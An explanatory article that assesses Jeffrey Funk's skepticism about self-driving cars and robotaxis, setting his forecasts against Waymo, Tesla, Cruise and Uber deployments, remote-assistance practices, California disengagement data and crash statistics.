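# Jeffrey Funk's skepticism about self-driving cars and robotaxi promises

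## Who is Jeffrey Funk, and how does he judge a new technology?

Jeffrey Funk is a retired professor and consultant who studies the economics of new technologies. He argues that companies, investors and journalists promise many of them years too early, and that today's start-ups lose far more money than earlier start-ups did. He often uses self-driving cars as an example, especially robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver. Tesla, Uber and Waymo, a sister company of Google, have all promised or built robotaxi services. Funk questions how soon such cars would work, how much human help they would need and whether they could ever pay for themselves.

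### From robots to start-up losses

Funk started out optimistic about robots. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1984 with a dissertation on the economics of robots. At the time, researchers expected expert systems (programs that follow hand-written rules) to make robots much cheaper to program. In the Mind Matters podcast interview *The State of Innovation and the Impact of AI*, he recalled assuming that much of what excites people now would be on sale by 1990, "because that's what my professors told me". Instead, robots spread slowly over the next forty years.

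His second enthusiasm, mobile internet, turned out better. Funk was living in Japan around 2000, when the country had the first successful mobile internet services, and he urged Western companies to take notice. Americans told him that the Japanese would stop using the internet on their phones once they had decent internet on their PCs. By 2004, three years before the iPhone, he was telling mobile operators to concentrate on apps, according to *Jeffrey Lee Funk*, a biography on the website of the technology conference COSM. He also won the NTT DoCoMo mobile science award in 2004.

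Funk moved to the National University of Singapore in 2007 and for seven years taught a course on the economics of new technologies, from superconductors to quantum computing. He updated the slides every year and noticed that many of the technologies had barely improved. He said in an interview that he gradually became pessimistic there, from about 2012. But he was more hopeful about quantum computing than about almost anything else, because the number of qubits (the units a quantum computer calculates with) kept rising.

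It is less clear when Funk turned against driverless cars. According to the COSM biography, the Singapore course identified their problems. But in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) placed driverless vehicles among the technologies emerging through rapid improvements in electronics, the internet and smartphones, and contrasted that group with science-based ideas such as fusion and hyperloop. Two years later he was listing driverless vehicles as part of a speculative bubble.

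His book *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* followed in 2024. A unicorn is a start-up that investors value at $1 billion or more before it goes public. The publisher's page, Harriman House's *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles*, lists self-driving vehicles, cryptocurrencies, the metaverse and delivery drones among technology bubbles. Salon's author page, *Jeffrey Lee Funk*, which predates the book's publication, gives a blunter working title, "Big Promises, Small Results".

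### The articles with Gary Smith

Funk wrote some of his criticism of AI with Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College who specialises in statistical fallacies and the misuse of data. Two of their joint articles, both from May 2021, discuss driverless cars. Slate published the better known one, *Why A.I. Moonshots Miss*, on May 4. Mind Matters published the other, *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost*, and The Wire Science republished it.

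Funk and Smith called the self-driving car a moonshot, meaning a wildly ambitious project with little chance of a quick payoff. Their evidence was the state of the industry in 2020, a year of layoffs, bankruptcies and cut-price sales in which Uber gave up its self-driving unit. They argued that successful technologies start in small, often overlooked uses and spread over decades. Transistors were first used in hearing aids and radios, and solar cells in satellites. Self-driving vehicles already worked in mining camps, large factories and university campuses, and Funk and Smith thought it better to perfect those uses before taking on crowded public roads.

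Both men wrote the other article, Mind Matters' *A World Without Work?* (2021), which is harsher. It says that self-driving cars operate safely only on "simple, well-defined routes", and that even there people usually monitor or control them. It describes the cars as "nowhere close to being trusted to travel anywhere in any weather". Both men are fellows of the Walter Bradley Center, the organisation behind Mind Matters, which professes "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". The outlet has a point of view about machines, but the claims about cars are factual enough to check.

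### What counts as a car driving itself

"Anywhere in any weather" is about the highest standard one could set. SAE International, an engineers' standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. According to Mind Matters' *self-driving cars*, a Level 1 car handles either the speed or the steering while a person supervises. A Level 2 car handles both, but the person must still watch the road. Both levels are driver assistance, and the person in the car remains responsible for the driving. Level 3 lets the driver look away but requires them to take over on request.

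A Level 4 car needs no human backup within its operating area, meaning the streets, speeds and weather in which a company lets its cars drive themselves. Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* quotes the engineer Steven Shladover, who defines Level 4 as "fully automated driving, restricted to specific environments". Only Level 5 has no such limits.

So a company can run a real robotaxi service in one city and still fall far short of the standard that Funk and Smith set. They cited an MIT task force's view that fully driverless systems would need at least a decade to spread over large areas. In a research brief for MIT's task force on the future of work, Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) similarly predicted that fully automated driving would stay in limited regions and climates for at least ten years, and that increasingly automated transport would thrive in the decades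 after that. Such forecasts conflict with promises of driverless cars everywhere but are compatible with robotaxi services in Phoenix or San Francisco.

People can help a self-driving car from inside or outside it. A safety monitor is a company employee in the car who can stop it or take over. Tesla has used them in a service it calls Robotaxi. Remote assistance comes from staff outside the car, who advise it or, in some systems, drive it. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system switches off during a test and a person takes over. A driverless mile is a mile with no human driver or safety monitor in the car, though remote staff may still help. Funk's later argument that self-driving cars are only "95 percent there" is about this hidden remote help. He made it in Mind Matters' *AI's Illusion of Rapid Progress* (2024), which he wrote alone.

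### Five questions for a new technology

In *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, an essay in the fall 2019 issue of the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Funk gives investors, journalists and officials five questions to ask before they believe in a technology. His main worked example is ride-hailing, which he calls ride-sharing. He mentions driverless cars only in passing, remarking on how hard it is for them to handle "every possible contingency". What follows therefore applies his questions to a case he did not work through himself.

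Funk first asks whether anyone is using the technology, what the customers say, and how the suppliers are doing financially. He considers both the number of installations and what the installed technology does, since a computer that plays chess is relevant to only a few niches. To judge the suppliers' finances, he likes to look at cumulative losses, the sum of their yearly losses. His benchmark is Amazon, which had lost about $3 billion in total when it became profitable. One of his articles, listed on Mind Matters' *Jeffrey Funk* page, puts Uber's cumulative losses at $29.1 billion.

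Funk and Smith wrote in 2021 that there were few self-driving vehicles, but that is no longer true in parts of some American cities. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, describes a ride in which a Waymo carrying one of its authors could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room, and there were more Waymos ahead and behind. The Sherwood News reporter took dozens of robotaxi rides, in rain and at night, and found them consistently good. One reporter's experience is a small sample, and the number of Waymos on a street doesn't show whether they are profitable.

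The second question is what advantage the new technology offers over the old one, and whether its cost structure is different. Ride-hailing fails this test, in Funk's view. It is more convenient than a taxi but uses the same kinds of cars, drivers and roads, so higher profits can come only from higher fares or lower pay for drivers. The driverless car has a better case because it eliminates the driver's pay, but the company has to buy sensors and computers and employ remote staff, and the car takes up as much road as before. *Regulating Robotaxis* lists possible gains in safety, rides for people who cannot drive, and time that passengers can use for something else. Funk's question is then whether the saved wages and the extra benefits exceed the new costs.

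Then he asks whether anything is measurably getting better. He concedes that new technologies always have problems, and judges them by their progress towards an acceptable cost and performance. His model is Moore's Law, the doubling of computer processing power about every two years, which engineers used for half a century to judge when a new product was becoming affordable. Online shopping benefited from a similar trend, as faster and cheaper internet connections let shops show pictures and video, and so Amazon and others could move from books to clothes. Funk could find no comparable improvement that was making ride-hailing cheaper to run.

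For driverless cars, the equivalent measures would be miles per disengagement, crashes per mile and cost per mile, each tracked over several years. Funk's 2017 paper counts in the cars' favour because it tied them to rapidly improving electronics. He has since argued that this improvement is stalling, and said in the Mind Matters interview that the cost per transistor no longer falls. But better software and more driving data can also improve the cars, so their progress doesn't depend on chip prices alone.

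For his fourth question, Funk judges a technology still early in development by an older, related one. He compares hyperloop with magnetically levitated trains and AI with Big Data, and writes that both comparisons suggest pessimism. This is the least rigorous of his five questions because it is so easy to choose a comparison that suits the conclusion, and for the driverless car that choice very nearly decides the answer. Funk and Smith chose IBM's Watson, which won at the quiz game Jeopardy and then disappointed in hospitals. They also chose farm work, where machines made workers more productive for decades before replacing them. Agriculture's share of American workers took from 1850 to 1950 to fall from 60% to 20%. In 2024 Funk chose Amazon's checkout-free shops, where more than 1,000 people in India were verifying what customers took off the shelves. An optimist could choose automated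 trains, which already run without drivers, although Human Transit points out that vehicles on fixed routes are much easier to automate than cars.

Last, Funk asks where further gains would come from. Proponents often cite learning curves, the fall in cost as a company makes more of something, but the effects of scale and new designs differ greatly between industries. Outside information technology, and perhaps batteries, he sees few technologies improving fast enough to justify long-term optimism. A robotaxi is only partly information technology. A company can spread the cost of developing the software and chips over as many cars as it likes, but every extra car still needs tyres, cleaning and somebody to fetch it when it gets stuck.

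Funk does not say how well a technology must do to pass. It may do badly on present use and well on the rate of improvement, as driverless cars arguably did in 2019, and he does not say which should weigh more. Assessments also go out of date, some of them quickly.

### Why hype spreads, and who should answer for it

Funk borrows his account of hype from the economist Robert Shiller, who described stock market booms as a psychological contagion in which rising prices seem to confirm a story, the media repeat it, and more buyers arrive. In technology, Funk adds, many people earn their living from the story. Venture capitalists need buyers for their start-ups. Consultants, whose numbers have grown fivefold since 1970, need clients who fear being left behind. University press offices exaggerate research results, and business schools teach that newcomers regularly overthrow established firms;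 courses in entrepreneurship went from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 in 2014. Websites want page views, and Funk's example for cars is a 2018 BBC article headlined "Why you have (probably) already bought your last car". He thinks the damage goes beyond lost money, because hype sends every start-up down the same path. Ride-hailing companies, for example, might have used their data to help design better bus routes, but they raced each other for growth. These incentives explain why people would exaggerate, but the five questions are needed to determine whether they did in a given case.

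His remedy is to hold experts, journalists and consultants accountable for bad forecasts. Funk had tried this himself in the 2017 paper, in which he scored the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's Technology Review picked in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. He looked up each one's market size, mostly as of 2015. Four had passed $10 billion in sales, 14 had not reached $100 million, and seven were too vague to measure. The magazine had also missed eight technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones. By comparison, a later review judged that more than 40% of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts had come true.

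Funk's method is rough. He took his sales figures from summaries of commercial market reports that he found through Google, and he counted "data mining" as a success based on a search for "big data". But he did set a time limit, answering the objection that the technologies needed longer by saying that a forecast isn't useful beyond ten or fifteen years. By that standard, the deadline for the driverless-car promises of the mid-2010s falls between about 2025 and 2030.

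Others have applied the same principle to self-driving cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and promised to score them every New Year's Day for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) is his fifth review. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, John Q (2021) reviewed his own blog posts, called his earlier enthusiasm "massively premature" and tried to work out where his reasoning had failed.

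Funk asks academics to check "their own" forecasts as well as other people's, so the rule applies to him too. But his opponents' forecasts are easier to check. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that there would be a million robotaxis by 2020. Funk and Smith's "nowhere close" includes no number or date, and when Funk wrote in 2024 that such systems "won't be done for years", he didn't say how many years.

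## Which robotaxi promises did Funk dispute, and what has been deployed since?

Funk and Smith criticised Uber's promises in 2021, and Funk criticised Elon Musk's in 2024, both after the promises had failed. But in 2019 Funk disputed the idea that ride-hailing and driverless cars would soon do away with private cars, before anyone could know the outcome.

### The promises and their dates

According to Funk, Musk promised in 2019 that there would be a million robotaxis by 2020. But a May 2019 press report, quoted by Brooks in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, says Musk told investors that Tesla would have a million cars with self-driving hardware on the road the next year. That promise is much easier to keep, because a car can have the cameras and computer for self-driving and still need a driver. Musk also spoke of robotaxis at the event, however, and Tesla had none in 2020. Musk had missed earlier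 dates too. In 2015 he predicted "complete autonomy" by 2017, according to Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019), a reprint from The Economist. Rinehart (2024), in *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while*, cites a 2013 prediction that Tesla would be making self-driving cars by 2016.

Uber wanted its own driverless fleet. In August 2016 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said of putting self-driving Ubers on the streets of Pittsburgh, "This is existential for us" (quoted in Chase's slides on the future of transport). CivicWell (2017) included Uber's planned driverless ride-hailing service in a timeline of industry announcements. In an article republished by The Wire Science, Funk and Smith complained that Uber had spent years calling self-driving vehicles the key to its future profits, then sold the unit building them. They did not say Uber had missed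 a target year.

In 2018, Waymo agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans from Fiat Chrysler for a ride-hailing service due to open in Phoenix that year. It could buy far fewer, so the number is better evidence of its ambition than of how many it expected to buy.

In his 2019 essay, Funk attributed the claim about private cars to "political conservatives and the tech sector", some of whom also thought public transport would become unnecessary. He gave its deadline only as "a few years", but earlier forecasts were more specific. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Lyft’s President Says Car Ownership Will ‘All But End’ in U.S. Cities*, reported that Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025. Zimmer also expected most Lyft rides to be driverless by 2021, according to The Next Web's *Lyft president John Zimmer is right* (2016). A year later,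 the economist Tony Seba and the investor James Arbib forecast that passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030. CleanTechnica's *80% of Private Cars Won’t Disappear by 2030* (2017) was an early rebuttal. The average American household still owns nearly two vehicles, according to CBT News' *Autonomous future back in focus as Waymo expands*.

| Promise | Made | Promised for | State in late 2026 | Named by Funk or Smith? |
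|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors | Yes, Funk in 2024 |
| Uber: its own driverless fleet | 2016 | No clear year | Abandoned. Uber sold the unit in 2020 and now offers other companies' cars | Yes, both in 2021 |
| Driverless cars and ride-hailing end private car ownership | By 2018 | "A few years" | Missed | Yes, Funk in 2019 |
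| Lyft: private ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2016 | 2025 | Missed | No, added |
| Lyft: most of its rides are driverless | 2016 | 2021 | Missed | No, added |
| Seba and Arbib: private car ownership falls 80% | 2017 | 2030 | Open, with no sign of it so far | No, added |
| Waymo: driverless taxi service in Phoenix | By 2018 | End of 2018 | Late. Safety monitors were still in the cars in October 2019; the service is now driverless | No, added |
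| Waymo: up to 62,000 minivans | 2018 | No clear year | Waymo's whole fleet was 3,000 to 3,700 cars in March 2026 | No, added |
| General Motors: a fleet without steering wheels or pedals | 2018 | 2019 | Dropped in June 2019 | No, added |

### What the companies have put on the road

In October 2019, Waymo looked like another disappointment. Its Phoenix service covered only part of the city, took only approved customers, and still had safety monitors behind the wheel, on wide, sunny streets that are among the easiest in the world to drive. Morgan Stanley had just cut its valuation of the company by 40%, to $105 billion, because of the delays. In October 2020, Waymo opened rides without a monitor to the public in Phoenix.

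Most of Waymo's growth since then is recent. It had given about 1 million paid rides in total by late 2023, 5 million by the end of 2024 and 10 million by the middle of 2025, according to press coverage in MishTalk's *Waymo Surges to 10 Million Paid Rides, Tesla Has Zero*. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) counted around 3,000 robotaxis in at least 10 cities. For the same month, Wikiwand, a mirror of Wikipedia, lists over 3,700 cars and 500,000 paid rides a week. At that rate, Waymo gives 10 million rides every 20 weeks, and each car averages roughly 19 trips a day.

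In November 2026, Fortune still reported more than half a million rides a week in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo had paused its driverless freeway rides by then. The weekly figures from March and November are too rounded to show how much the service grew between those months, but they do show that Waymo has been running at this scale for most of a year.

Tesla started its Austin service in June 2025, five years after Musk's deadline, with a few cars, invited customers and a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. When the Sherwood News reporter tried a Tesla Robotaxi, a person sat in the driver's seat. Miles driven with a monitor or driver in the car do not count as driverless. Musk announced the first Austin rides without a monitor in January 2026. The size of Tesla's fleet is hard to determine, but Fortune called Waymo the country's largest self-driving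 car company that March, so Tesla presumably had fewer than 3,000 robotaxis, or less than 0.3% of the promised million.

Tesla's next step is the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which Musk unveiled in October 2024. Rinehart quotes him as saying in 2019 that Tesla would make such a car in "probably two years". The Cybercab has since come under federal investigation. A monitor on board could stop the car but not steer it, which removes Tesla's usual fallback.

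In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety monitor at the wheel killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Two years later, Uber sold its self-driving unit, which had lost more than $300 million in nine months, according to CBT News. Uber invested $400 million in Aurora, another self-driving company, according to Potomac Institute's *Autonomous Vehicles*. Lyft sold its own self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary soon afterwards.

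Uber has returned to robotaxis as a middleman. People in Austin and Atlanta can book a Waymo in the Uber app, and Uber finds the parking, installs the chargers and trains the people who look after the sensors. In January 2026, Fortune reported that the start-up Waabi would deploy 25,000 robotaxis with Uber. That is several times the size of Waymo's fleet, and Waabi has no comparable service. Funk's first question, whether anyone is using it yet, applies to this plan as well as it did to Uber's 2016 plan.

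Cruise, owned by General Motors, was once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and regulators banned the service as an "unreasonable risk to public safety". General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024, according to Contrary Research's *The trillion dollar battle to build a robotaxi empire*. Amazon's Zoox cars now carry passengers.

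The other large robotaxi services are in China. Baidu said its Apollo Go robotaxis were giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, roughly what Waymo had reported that spring. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets. The evidence against "nowhere close" therefore comes from more than one American company, though neither Funk nor Smith discusses the Chinese robotaxis in the articles on driverless cars described here.

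### Scoring Funk's own forecasts

Funk was right about private cars. Even by the higher count of its fleet, Waymo has about one robotaxi for every 67,000 passenger vehicles that Seba and Arbib expected on American roads in 2020. This was also his easiest call, because cars last a long time and a service that barely existed in 2019 could not have replaced them within a few years even if the technology had worked perfectly.

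Funk came closest to a dated forecast in December 2019, when he looked at 40 well-funded American AI start-ups in *AI and Economic Productivity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (Funk, 2019). He doubted that any of them would give the economy a big boost over the next decade. Only one, Zoox, was building driverless passenger cars. Funk thought this fit with the pessimism of executives at Ford, General Motors and Mercedes-Benz, who did not expect large numbers of driverless vehicles "anytime soon" despite the $35 billion already spent on research.

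The executives were right for at least four years. Whether a few thousand cars in 2026 count as "large numbers" is subjective. For Zoox, the decade runs until the end of 2029, and the company has had no detectable effect on the American economy so far.

But Funk's count of start-ups was poor evidence. Waymo belonged to Alphabet and Cruise to General Motors, so a list of independent start-ups necessarily left out two of the leading developers. His list also included OpenAI. He took its vague mission as a sign that useful products would take "many years", but ChatGPT came out three years later.

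Funk and Smith used different standards in different places in their 2021 forecasts. In the Slate article, they wrote that a robotaxi able to drive without a human everywhere, in any weather, "remains elusive". That is still true, since even Waymo operates in a limited set of metropolitan areas. They also cited an MIT forecast that expansion over large areas would take at least a decade. That forecast cannot be judged before the middle of 2030, and people will disagree about what counts as a large area.

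Their harsher article from the same month has held up less well. It claimed that self-driving cars were safe only on simple, well-defined routes, but Waymo's customers in Phoenix were already choosing their own destinations within the company's operating area, with nobody at the wheel. Funk and Smith also wrote that people "usually" monitored the cars, which was fair to the industry as a whole but overlooked Waymo, the important exception.

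Funk and Smith advised starting with self-driving vehicles on campuses and in mines, but Waymo succeeded by another route. It still started somewhere easy, in Phoenix, which was a niche for robotaxis as hearing aids were for the transistor. Funk and Smith's general account of how technologies spread fits Waymo better than their specific advice does.

Funk's worst-timed criticism came in November 2022, when he wrote in Mind Matters' *Tech bubble?* that progress on self-driving vehicles was "devilishly" slow. He said they would have to learn thousands of unusual situations, known as edge cases, before they could match human drivers. He gave no measure of progress, which is odd because he asks others for one. If paid rides are a fair measure, the slow period was nearly over. Waymo passed a million paid rides in total about a year later and was giving 500,000 a week by March 2026.

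In the same article, Funk made a prediction about congestion that is easier to test. He argued that robotaxis, like ride-hailing drivers, would spend much of their time looking for customers, and that "no amount of training an AI system will solve it". He may well be right, since software can shorten the empty trip to the next passenger but can't eliminate it. Comparing the share of miles that robotaxis and Ubers drive empty in the same city would test his prediction.

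By April 2024, Funk was calling self-driving vehicles "always a few years away" in the Mind Matters article on AI's illusion of rapid progress. Taken literally, this was false, because people in Phoenix and San Francisco were already paying for driverless rides. His complaint was that the cars were only "95 percent there", but Waymo's service exists regardless of how much remote help it needs.

Funk argued that the last few percentage points usually take as long as the first 95%. He did not work out a date from this, but it implies one. Google began its self-driving project in January 2009, so if it had reached 95% in April 2024, after about 15 years, it would finish around 2039. But Funk never says what the 95% is a percentage of. It could be miles, trips or situations, and a car that needs advice on 5% of its trips is far less finished than one that needs it on 5% of unusual situations.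 His target of "99.99% or higher" has the same problem. This makes "won't be done for years" too vague to score, though naming the unit, the threshold and the year would easily fix it.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) shows that a sceptic can make dated predictions. Brooks was reacting to the same hype, including fears that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear. Funk's undated remarks can make him look right for longer than he deserves, but he also gets less credit for them. He saw in 2019 that the industry's schedule was unrealistic, which would have been an impressive forecast if he had attached a number. His more hopeful 2017 paper now reads better than much of his later writing on driverless cars.

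### The reply that the pessimism went too far

Pessimism about self-driving cars was common by the autumn of 2022. Fortune's *A long cold winter is here for self driving cars* (2022) relayed Bloomberg Businessweek's argument that the technology was stuck in an endless loop of testing. According to that argument, nobody could predict every edge case, so the cars would never be good enough until computers acquired something like human reasoning. Funk made a milder version of the same point in his article on edge cases, published a month later.

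One reply to Funk is that Waymo didn't need to predict every situation. A car that can detect when it can't handle a situation, stop safely and request advice can carry passengers long before it can deal with everything on the road, as long as it doesn't need help too often. Funk would call such a car 95% there, but it still gets passengers to their destinations.

Several writers changed their minds as the services grew. Rinehart used to cite Musk's predictions to show that AI hype was overblown, but by September 2024 described this as a past habit, though under a title that still predicted a wait. The Sherwood News reporter conceded that it "pains me to say" how good the rides were, and came to prefer them to Ubers with human drivers. These opinions don't show that robotaxis will spread everywhere, but they do point to a weakness in the sceptics' case, which relied heavily on examples from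 the people who made the wildest promises. Musk's missed deadlines are good evidence about Musk but little evidence about Waymo, which Funk's articles of 2022 and 2024 do not mention. The 2024 article also came out before most of Waymo's growth, so it cannot count as his response to that growth.

Contrary Research judges that self-driving companies as a group have little to show for their spending, with Waymo as "the one exception". An investor who had followed Funk's advice and avoided the whole field would have missed Waymo but also avoided Cruise, Uber's unit and most of the others. His advice therefore holds up fairly well as skepticism about start-ups, but Waymo is evidence against the conclusion that the cars would not work.

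The optimists have also pushed back their dates. In 2016, Zimmer predicted that most Lyft rides would be driverless within five years. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Uber's chief executive believes most Uber rides could be driverless within a couple of decades. In 2019, Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's self-driving project, said the cars would appear gradually over 30 to 50 years. Both of these longer forecasts are largely compatible with Funk's criticism of the 2016 promises.

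## How well do the cars drive without human help?

Funk's most concrete criticism of self-driving cars is that hidden workers do part of the work. In an April 2024 article for Mind Matters, he grouped the cars with products that only seemed automatic. Presto Voice sold automated ordering to drive-through restaurants, but workers in the Philippines helped with more than 70% of the orders. Human operators did most of the work of M, an assistant that Facebook launched in 2015. Funk called self-driving vehicles the "obvious example" of the same illusion because remote workers control many of them. He described such systems as "only 95 percent there", with human workers making up the other 5%.

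### What the last 5% would take

Improving from a 95% success rate to Funk's target of 99.99% means reducing failures from one in 20 attempts to one in 10,000. That is a factor of 500, or about nine halvings, whereas getting from constant failure to 95% takes only a little over four. If every halving took equally long, going from 95% to 99.99% would take about twice as long as everything before it, so Funk's rule that the last few points take as long as the first 95% would be rather optimistic. The pace may not be steady, though, because the remaining failures may be harder to find, or a new method may remove many of them at once.

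But the 95% is not a measurement of any car. The only similar figure in Funk's article is for language models, the best of which make things up in 3 to 5% of their answers.

How independent Cruise's cars were depends on the measure used. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, remote assistance was in session 2 to 4% of the time the cars were on the road in 2023, so they drove without it 96 to 98% of the time. But a session began in roughly one mile out of every four or five, which puts Cruise well short of Funk's 95% when measured by distance. In California tests in 2019, however, its cars averaged 12,221 miles between disengagements, as Claims Journal (2020) reported, so they drove more than 99.99% of their miles without one. By that measure, Cruise had passed Funk's final target years before he set it.

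Funk's broader aim was to challenge Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within two years. He argued that such forecasts assume that self-driving cars and checkout-free shops already work. His warning about products with hidden workers is sound, but slow progress on the road is poor evidence of slow progress elsewhere. The amount of human help in his examples varies enormously, so they don't show that AI as a whole is stuck at 95%. Errors also matter more in some jobs than in others. A car may have only a second to avoid a crash, whereas a person or another program can check computer code before anyone uses it.

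### Advising a car and driving it

Cruise said its remote staff gave the cars directions but did not steer them. A car often requested help before it was certain to need it, for example when construction blocked its path or it could not identify an object. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said many sessions ended before a person had looked, according to Teslarati. The company had about one remote adviser for every 15 to 20 cars. Cars were in help sessions 2 to 4% of the time, so each adviser would have been busy for 30 to 80% of a shift.

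After the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* that he suspected the cars would be in serious trouble without them. But he conceded that nobody outside the company knew what the workers were doing, and that many of the interventions might be trivial.

California's rules now distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When the car can't handle a situation, a remote assistant gives it information, advice or a new goal, but the car does the driving.

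Waymo says its remote staff only advise. In a letter to Congress quoted in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company said they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". The one exception is a US team that handles crashes and other incidents, which can move a stopped car. Tesla told the Office of Senator Markey that its remote staff may take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, March 2026). Funk's phrase "controlled by remote workers" is misleading about how Waymo normally operates, but it could fairly describe some situations at Tesla.

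About 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, or at least twice as many cars per person as at Cruise. Even if every agent were advising one car, they would be helping only about 2% of the fleet, or about 5% of the cars on the road if half were parked. The actual share could be much lower. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot check Funk's 5%.

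Remote help mostly keeps trips going, and it usually comes too late to prevent a crash. Fortune (2024) reported that when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, remote staff received a three-second video only after the car had misjudged the collision and begun to pull over. A car has to brake for a child or a red light by itself, so crash statistics largely measure the software, even when people help with the rest of the trip.

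The companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore unsafe suggestions from remote workers. But federal accident investigators found that a Waymo had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker before illegally passing a school bus with its stop sign extended. Half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad and need only a local driving licence. Markey's office suggested that this, or a slow connection, might have contributed to the incident, but did not establish either.

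Another weakness is that many cars can need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dead traffic lights better. Still, 70 people may be enough to help the cars on an ordinary day but far too few in a blackout, which supports Funk's view better than any average does.

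### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, California published the best-known figures on how often people took over from self-driving cars. Every company testing on the state's public roads under a permit, with or without a safety monitor, had to file an annual disengagement report. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the monitor had to take control immediately for safety. In a car with nobody at the wheel, it counted if someone had to switch the system off for safety.

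According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports left out simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and driver-assistance systems. Companies also did not have to report disengagements in services that ran under a deployment permit, so the reports covered Waymo's test cars but not its main robotaxi service.

To get miles per disengagement, one divides the miles that a company's cars drove themselves in tests by the number of disengagements. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives the raw counts for three companies in the 2025 reporting year:

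| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used Nuro's low figure to attack Uber's plan to run robotaxis with Nuro's technology. The gap between Nuro and the others is so large that it probably reflects a real difference. But the table also shows Zoox's figure as three times Waymo's, which is much harder to believe because Waymo runs much more driverless service.

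The DMV says the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. Each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report. Companies train their monitors to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, as Robohub (2019) pointed out, so a cautious company can look worse than a reckless one. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* that a company wanting to look good could also drive "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do its real testing elsewhere.

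Comparing one company's figures over time is not much more reliable. Apple's test cars had a disengagement about every 1.1 miles in 2018, according to VentureBeat, and one every 118 miles in 2019 (64 in 7,544 miles). That would be a hundredfold improvement, but Apple had also cut its test driving by 90%, and the figures don't show whether the cars or the tests had changed.

Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from about 5,600 to 11,000 in one year and to 13,219 in 2019. By 2025 the figure had reached only 19,234, a gain of about 45% in six years. This looks like a slow final stage of progress and could seem to prove Funk right, but over the same six years Waymo took the monitors out of its passenger service, and the calculation stopped including miles driven under its deployment permit. Funk's 2024 article does not use the disengagement reports, and a web search found no comment on them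 by Funk or his co-author Gary Smith, so this reading should not be attributed to either man.

California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report total miles and every "immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. Unlike the old reports, these also cover robotaxis in regular service. The first quarterly reports were due by the end of September, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). They should show how often the cars get completely stuck, but not how often they keep driving after getting advice from a person.

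### Crashes compared with human drivers

The crash record is a stronger test of the software, at least for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. Its estimate for crashes causing a serious injury or death is a 95% reduction. Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

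The human figure comes from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters.

The choice of benchmark matters more when comparing cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix. Most of that difference between the cities comes from the human rate, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56.

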